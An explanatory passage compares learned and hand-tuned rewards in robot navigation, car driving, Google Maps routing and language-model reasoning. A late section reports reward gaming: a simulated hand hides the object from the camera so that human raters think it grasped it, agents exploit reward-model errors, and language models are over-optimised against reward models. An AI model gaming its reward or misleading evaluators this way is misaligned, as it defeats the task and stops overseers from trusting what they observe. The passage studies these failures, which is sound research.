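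*Learning from Demonstration for Autonomous Navigation in Complex Unstructured Terrain* (Silver, Bagnell and Stentz, 2010) describes how engineers first set the costs for the Crusher vehicle's onboard sensors by hand, over more than three years. According to the version-control logs, they made 145 changes to the structure of the formula and more than 300 to its parameters, which took hundreds of hours. For the learned costs, operators drove Crusher by remote control for about 3 kilometres, which took a few hours.

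LEARCH, the learning algorithm that Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell describe in *Learning to Search*, plans a path with the current costs, raises the cost of the terrain on that path, lowers the cost of the terrain on the demonstrator's path, and repeats. Suppose the demonstrator drives 14 metres over grass to get round some bushes, while the direct path crosses 6 metres of grass and 4 metres of bushes. If both terrains cost 1 per metre, the direct path has the lower total cost. LEARCH adjusts the costs until a metre of bushes costs more than twice as much as a metre of grass, at which point the detour has the lower total cost.

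Silver and colleagues tested the hand-tuned costs and three learned versions on 295 short trips each, more than 150 kilometres in all.

| Terrain costs | Average speed (m/s) | Motor current (A) | Safety stops per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned | 3.24 | 7.53 | 0.027 |
| Learned for the long-range planner | 3.34 | 7.11 | 0.054 |
| Learned for the short-range planner | 3.28 | 7.35 | 0.034 |
| Learned for the short-range planner, with adjusted demonstrations | 3.39 | 7.02 | 0.030 |

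Crusher's long-range planner does not account for the limits on how the vehicle can turn, while its short-range planner chooses only movements the vehicle can make. The costs learned for the long-range planner were too low to make the short-range planner steer around obstacles, and the number of safety stops doubled. A learned reward can therefore suit one planner and fail with another, much as the experts' rewards for the hungry agent often suited only one learning algorithm.

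For the last version in the table, the researchers replaced each demonstrated movement with a similar one that the short-range planner could make. Crusher then drove faster than with the hand-tuned costs and put less strain on its motors. The difference in safety stops was not statistically significant, but the rates imply only about eight stops with the hand-tuned costs and nine with the learned ones, so the test could hardly have detected a difference.

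The comparison of effort is also somewhat biased towards learning, because it counts years of changes to the hand-tuned formula but leaves out the work of developing LEARCH. The learned costs also relied on features that engineers had already built. Even so, the difference in effort is very large, and it recurs whenever the sensor software changes. Engineers may then have to retune a formula by hand, whereas with recorded demonstrations they can reprocess the recordings and learn new costs.

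### Drawing paths on a satellite image

Crusher also plans with costs based on satellite and aerial images. In a timed test on a site of 2 square kilometres, an expert needed 40 minutes to sort the terrain into classes and another 20 to set a cost for each class. Drawing example paths for LEARCH took 12 minutes.

The researchers then measured how far the planned paths strayed from other paths a person had drawn, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match. The hand-set map scored 0.56 and the learned map 0.43. When LEARCH was limited to the expert's five terrain classes, it scored 0.52. Better weights therefore account for only about a third of the improvement, and the rest came from information the classes left out.

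LEARCH is trained to match human paths, so this measure favours it. Two field tests provide a fairer check. Crusher drove the same course with each map, and the researchers added up the cost of the ground it crossed, using the hand-tuned formula for its onboard sensors. With the learned map, the total was 23% lower on one course and 15% lower on the other, although Crusher travelled slightly further. Learned maps were the default from 2007.

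### From a parking lot to ordinary roads

Abbeel, Dolgov and colleagues (2008), in *Apprenticeship learning for motion planning, with application to parking lot navigation*, used a few demonstrations to infer how a robotic car should balance the costs in its planner. Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues (2022), in *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that early parking-lot methods could learn several driving styles from a handful of demonstrations, but only in static surroundings and with carefully handcrafted features.

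Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, compared IRL directly with an expert's tuning, using a Volkswagen planner that considers about 4,000 possible manoeuvres in each cycle. The planner's reward had 12 features, including acceleration, closeness to kerbs and distance from the centre of the lane. They measured how far the planner's choice was from a human driver's path. When IRL started from the expert's weights, it reduced this distance by 22% on straight roads and 4% on curvy ones.

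The expert had tuned one reward for driving in general, while IRL learned a separate reward for each type of road. This difference probably explains part of the improvement. The tests also replayed recorded drives with the detection of other road users switched off. They show that learning can refine an expert's weights for following a road, but not how well either reward would work in traffic.

### Choosing routes in Google Maps

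Route choice offers far more demonstrations. Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, learned a reward from 110 million trips navigated with the app. Their baseline was the predicted travel time plus hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. They counted a suggested route as correct only if it matched the traveller's route exactly.

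Worldwide, a reward based on travel time alone matched 38.9% of car trips, and adding hand-tuned penalties raised this to 42.8%. The learned reward matched 49.6%, about 16% more than the hand-tuned version. The table gives results for nine metropolitan areas, where the researchers tested more versions. RHIP is their own IRL algorithm, which considers many possible routes near the traveller's path and only the best route beyond that.

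| Reward | Car trips matched | Motorcycle and scooter trips matched |
|---|---|---|
| Travel time | 40.3% | 45.1% |
| Travel time and hand-tuned penalties | 42.7% | 44.8% |
| Weighted sum learned with LEARCH | 42.4% | 46.9% |
| Weighted sum learned with RHIP | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Largest reward model learned with RHIP | 50.3% | 55.6% |

The hand-tuned penalties did not improve routes for motorcycles and scooters, which may be why learning improved those routes the most. For cars, a weighted sum learned with LEARCH did no better than the hand-tuned penalties, while one learned with RHIP gained 2.8 percentage points, so the choice of learning algorithm matters. Most of the remaining gain came from adding a separate adjustment for every road segment. The largest model has 360 million parameters worldwide, far more than anyone could set by hand.

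Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, gives an example from Nottingham. The map data marked a road as private because it had a large gate, so the app sent drivers on a long detour along a narrow street. The gate was almost never closed, and drivers regularly used the road. The learned reward corrected the mistake by making that one segment more attractive. Lowering the penalty by hand for all gated roads would have sent other drivers to gates that were closed.

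Such local detail may not apply elsewhere. In a test of five cities, a reward learned in Barcelona was 9.1% less accurate in Syracuse than one learned in Syracuse itself. The worldwide system avoids this problem by learning a separate reward for each region.

A route that matches the one a traveller took may not serve them well, since they may have taken a bad route for lack of a better suggestion. Many of the recorded trips presumably followed the app's own advice, so the demonstrations partly reflect the old reward. This would tend to favour the baseline in the comparison, but it could also carry some of the old reward's mistakes into the new one. Barnes describes improvements in live tests with users but gives no overall figure for them.

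### A learned driver on the Las Vegas Strip

Phan-Minh and colleagues, at the self-driving company Motional, tested a learned reward on public roads. Their system, DriveIRL, generates 50 to 150 possible paths for the car, removes those that fail a safety check, and scores the rest with a neural network. They trained and tested the network on about 556 hours of expert driving in Las Vegas, excluding lane changes.

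The DriveIRL paper compared DriveIRL with the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the car ahead. This is a weaker test than comparing it with a planner that has a carefully tuned reward. The table shows results from simulations that replayed recorded traffic. In the last column, lower numbers mean the car stayed closer to the expert's path.

| Driver | Collision rate | Tailgating rate | Comfort score | Distance from the expert |
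|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward and safety check | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.815 | 2.20 |
| Learned reward alone | 0.3% | 1.7% | 0.830 | 2.35 |
| Intelligent Driver Model | 0.5% | 1.9% | 0.898 | 4.48 |

The learned reward produced more human-like driving, while the formula gave a more comfortable ride. But the comfort scores may be too low because the simulation moved the car along its path without modelling its motion. The recorded cars also couldn't react to the simulated car, which can cause collisions that real drivers would have avoided.

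Without the safety check, the car drove 8.8 of 11 miles on the Strip autonomously, and the safety driver took over twice because of unwanted behaviour. With the check, it drove 6.9 of 8.5 miles autonomously, and the driver took over only where the rules required it, such as in construction zones. These drives show that the system works in heavy traffic, but they are far too short to measure how safe it is.

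### Learning to reward good reasoning

For language models, the main hand-set alternative to a learned reward is an answer checker, a program that gives a reward if the final answer is right. It needs no reward weights, but it works only for questions whose answers a program can check. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) tried to learn a reward from written-out solutions instead.

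Fanconi and colleagues' method, R-AIRL, adapts adversarial IRL. A second model, the critic, learns to distinguish good reasoning from bad, and its output serves as the reward for the model being trained. If the critic only had to separate expert solutions from the model's own, it could rely on their style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore label the model's solution as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. They also introduce errors into some expert solutions, for instance by changing a number, and label those as bad.

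They trained three small open models on school mathematics, medical questions and a broad mix of academic questions. The table averages the three models' scores. The copying column shows supervised fine-tuning, the language-model version of behaviour cloning. For R-AIRL, the table uses the best of three versions in each case, which makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice.

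| Questions | Copying the solutions | Learned reward (R-AIRL) | Answer checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 71.1% | 85.6% | 88.0% |
| Medicine | 70.8% | 71.5% | 74.6% |
| Mixed academic subjects | 49.7% | 49.8% | 53.0% |

The answer checker did best for every model on every set of questions. The learned reward did far better than copying on mathematics, but about the same on the other two sets, and worse for one of the three models.

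R-AIRL also depends on something close to an answer checker, because it compares the model's final answers with the expert's. In a separate test with a smaller model, accuracy on the mathematics problems was 56% with this comparison and 31% without it. The demonstrations thus supplied both examples of reasoning and final answers, and much of the benefit in mathematics came from the answers. The comparison would be much less useful for an essay or a business plan, because two good experts rarely reach identical conclusions. Fanconi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested open-ended tasks.

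Unlike a check of the final answer, a learned reward can be used to pick the most promising of several attempts when the right answer is unknown, and to help locate mistakes. When the models produced 16 attempts per question, choosing the one with the highest learned reward beat choosing at random in 26 of 27 settings, by up to 17.4 percentage points. When errors were planted in correct solutions, the best critic's reward fell most sharply close to the error in 86% of cases, compared with about 56% by chance.

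### Learned rewards can be gamed too

A learned reward is still a proxy, and an agent can exploit it. OpenAI described an example from the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues, in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. The hand instead moved between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding it, and the people comparing video clips of its behaviour approved. The researchers added thick lines to the scene to make depth easier to see.

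The hand that only appeared to grasp the object learned from people's comparisons, not from demonstrations. The reward model may have predicted their choices accurately, since the people themselves were misled by what they could see. Demonstrations would have made this trick harder, because a demonstrator who really grasps the object puts the fingers around it. But if the learned reward depended only on the camera image, hovering in the right place might still have looked like a grasp.

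Agents can also exploit errors in the reward model. Suppose a learned reward scores most of the delivery robot's possible routes correctly but greatly overrates one in a thousand, all of them bad. A program that picks the highest-scoring of 10 random routes chooses an overrated one about 1% of the time. With 1,000 routes, it does so 63% of the time, and with 10,000, almost always. A modest search therefore mostly finds better routes, but a very thorough one finds the model's mistakes, which researchers call over-optimisation.

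When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, an agent playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Collecting new comparisons during training helps because people can judge the behaviour that the agent has since discovered.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured over-optimisation in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models to predict its choices. As they optimised harder against a smaller model, the score from that model kept rising, but the score from the large model rose at first and then fell. Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the over-optimisation.

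R-AIRL updates its critic throughout training, but Fanconi and colleagues still found runs in which the learned reward rose without lasting gains in accuracy. This was more common when the critic scored every word or part of a word instead of only the end of a solution. One model trained this way got 38.4% of the mathematics problems right, compared with 70.1% when trained to copy the solutions. The researchers think frequent scoring gives the critic's mistakes more influence.

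A ready-made model used to evaluate behaviour can have the same weakness. In Sadikoglu and colleagues' test, for example, the video model evaluated the crab-like walk incorrectly. Learning a reward removes the need to write a formula, but someone still has to check the agent's behaviour against a measure it wasn't trained on.

### Hand-set limits and learned style

The driving systems in these comparisons all contain hand-set parts. The Volkswagen planner picks the manoeuvre with the highest learned reward among those that satisfy fixed constraints. Google's learned reward starts from the hand-tuned penalties. Crusher first combined learned costs for satellite images with hand-tuned costs for its onboard sensors, and engineers later replaced the hand-tuned costs with learned ones.

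DriveIRL has the clearest division of labour. Its safety check assumes that the car follows a proposed path for one second and then brakes firmly, at 2.5 metres per second squared, while other vehicles brake at 3.5. The path passes if the car always stays at least 1.5 metres from the vehicle ahead. Suppose both vehicles are travelling at 10 metres per second and the path keeps that speed for the first second. The car then needs 30 metres to stop and the vehicle ahead needs about 14, so the gap has to be at least 17 metres. (This ignores a limit on how abruptly the car may start braking, which makes the required gap a little longer.)

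A rule of this kind suits collisions because careful drivers provide little evidence of how bad a crash is. Someone who never hits anything shows only that avoiding a crash was worth the small delays this caused, just as the owner's long walk set only a lower limit on the value of her vase. Hand-set crash penalties aren't a dependable substitute, since the penalties in many published driving rewards were far too small. The safety check needs no penalty because it removes dangerous paths before the network scores them, so comfort or progress can't make up for a collision.

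Driving style is the opposite case. Drivers constantly show how quickly they like to pull away and how much room they leave, but few could put these preferences into numbers. A moderate error in style makes the ride less pleasant but is unlikely to injure anyone, at least if the safety check works.

But the check relies on its own assumptions. If the vehicle ahead brakes twice as hard as the check assumes, it stops in about 7 metres less, and the car has to brake harder than planned to avoid it. Anyone can read and dispute these assumptions, which would be much harder with the network's roughly 88,700 parameters.

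Developers have combined the two approaches for language models too. Fanconi and colleagues describe earlier methods that add a learned reward to the one from the answer checker, so that a model is rewarded both for reasoning like the expert and for getting the answer right.

### Where each approach fails first

Hand-set rewards tend to fail first when there are many small trade-offs. Phan-Minh and colleagues observe that improving a car's behaviour in one situation by hand often makes it worse in another. Local exceptions cause similar problems, since nobody has time to write a rule for each one. Designers can usually see these failures and correct them one at a time, but new ones keep appearing.

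The first failures of learned rewards often come from the demonstrations. One of Crusher's operators drove towards a dead end, saw it and turned back. A program that treats the whole drive as a plan made at the start will try to learn a reward that favours the detour, although the operator only took it because he or she hadn't yet seen the dead end. Two other demonstrated paths passed slightly too close to some trees, which kept LEARCH from raising the cost of trees enough. When the researchers let it smooth the paths a little, the learned cost of trees roughly tripled.

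Silver and colleagues wrote software to find and remove moments that didn't fit the rest of a drive. In one test, removing about 10% of the data slightly improved the match to new demonstrations. For DriveIRL, Phan-Minh and colleagues also filtered out potentially unsafe paths before matching the rest to the expert's driving. When they skipped this step, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.1% to 3.6%. The human drivers hadn't crashed, but the planner's nearest available path was sometimes more dangerous than theirs.

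The designer's choice of features matters as much for a learned reward as for a hand-set one. DriveIRL's collision rate rose to 5.5% without the feature that estimates the time to a collision, even though the demonstrations were the same.
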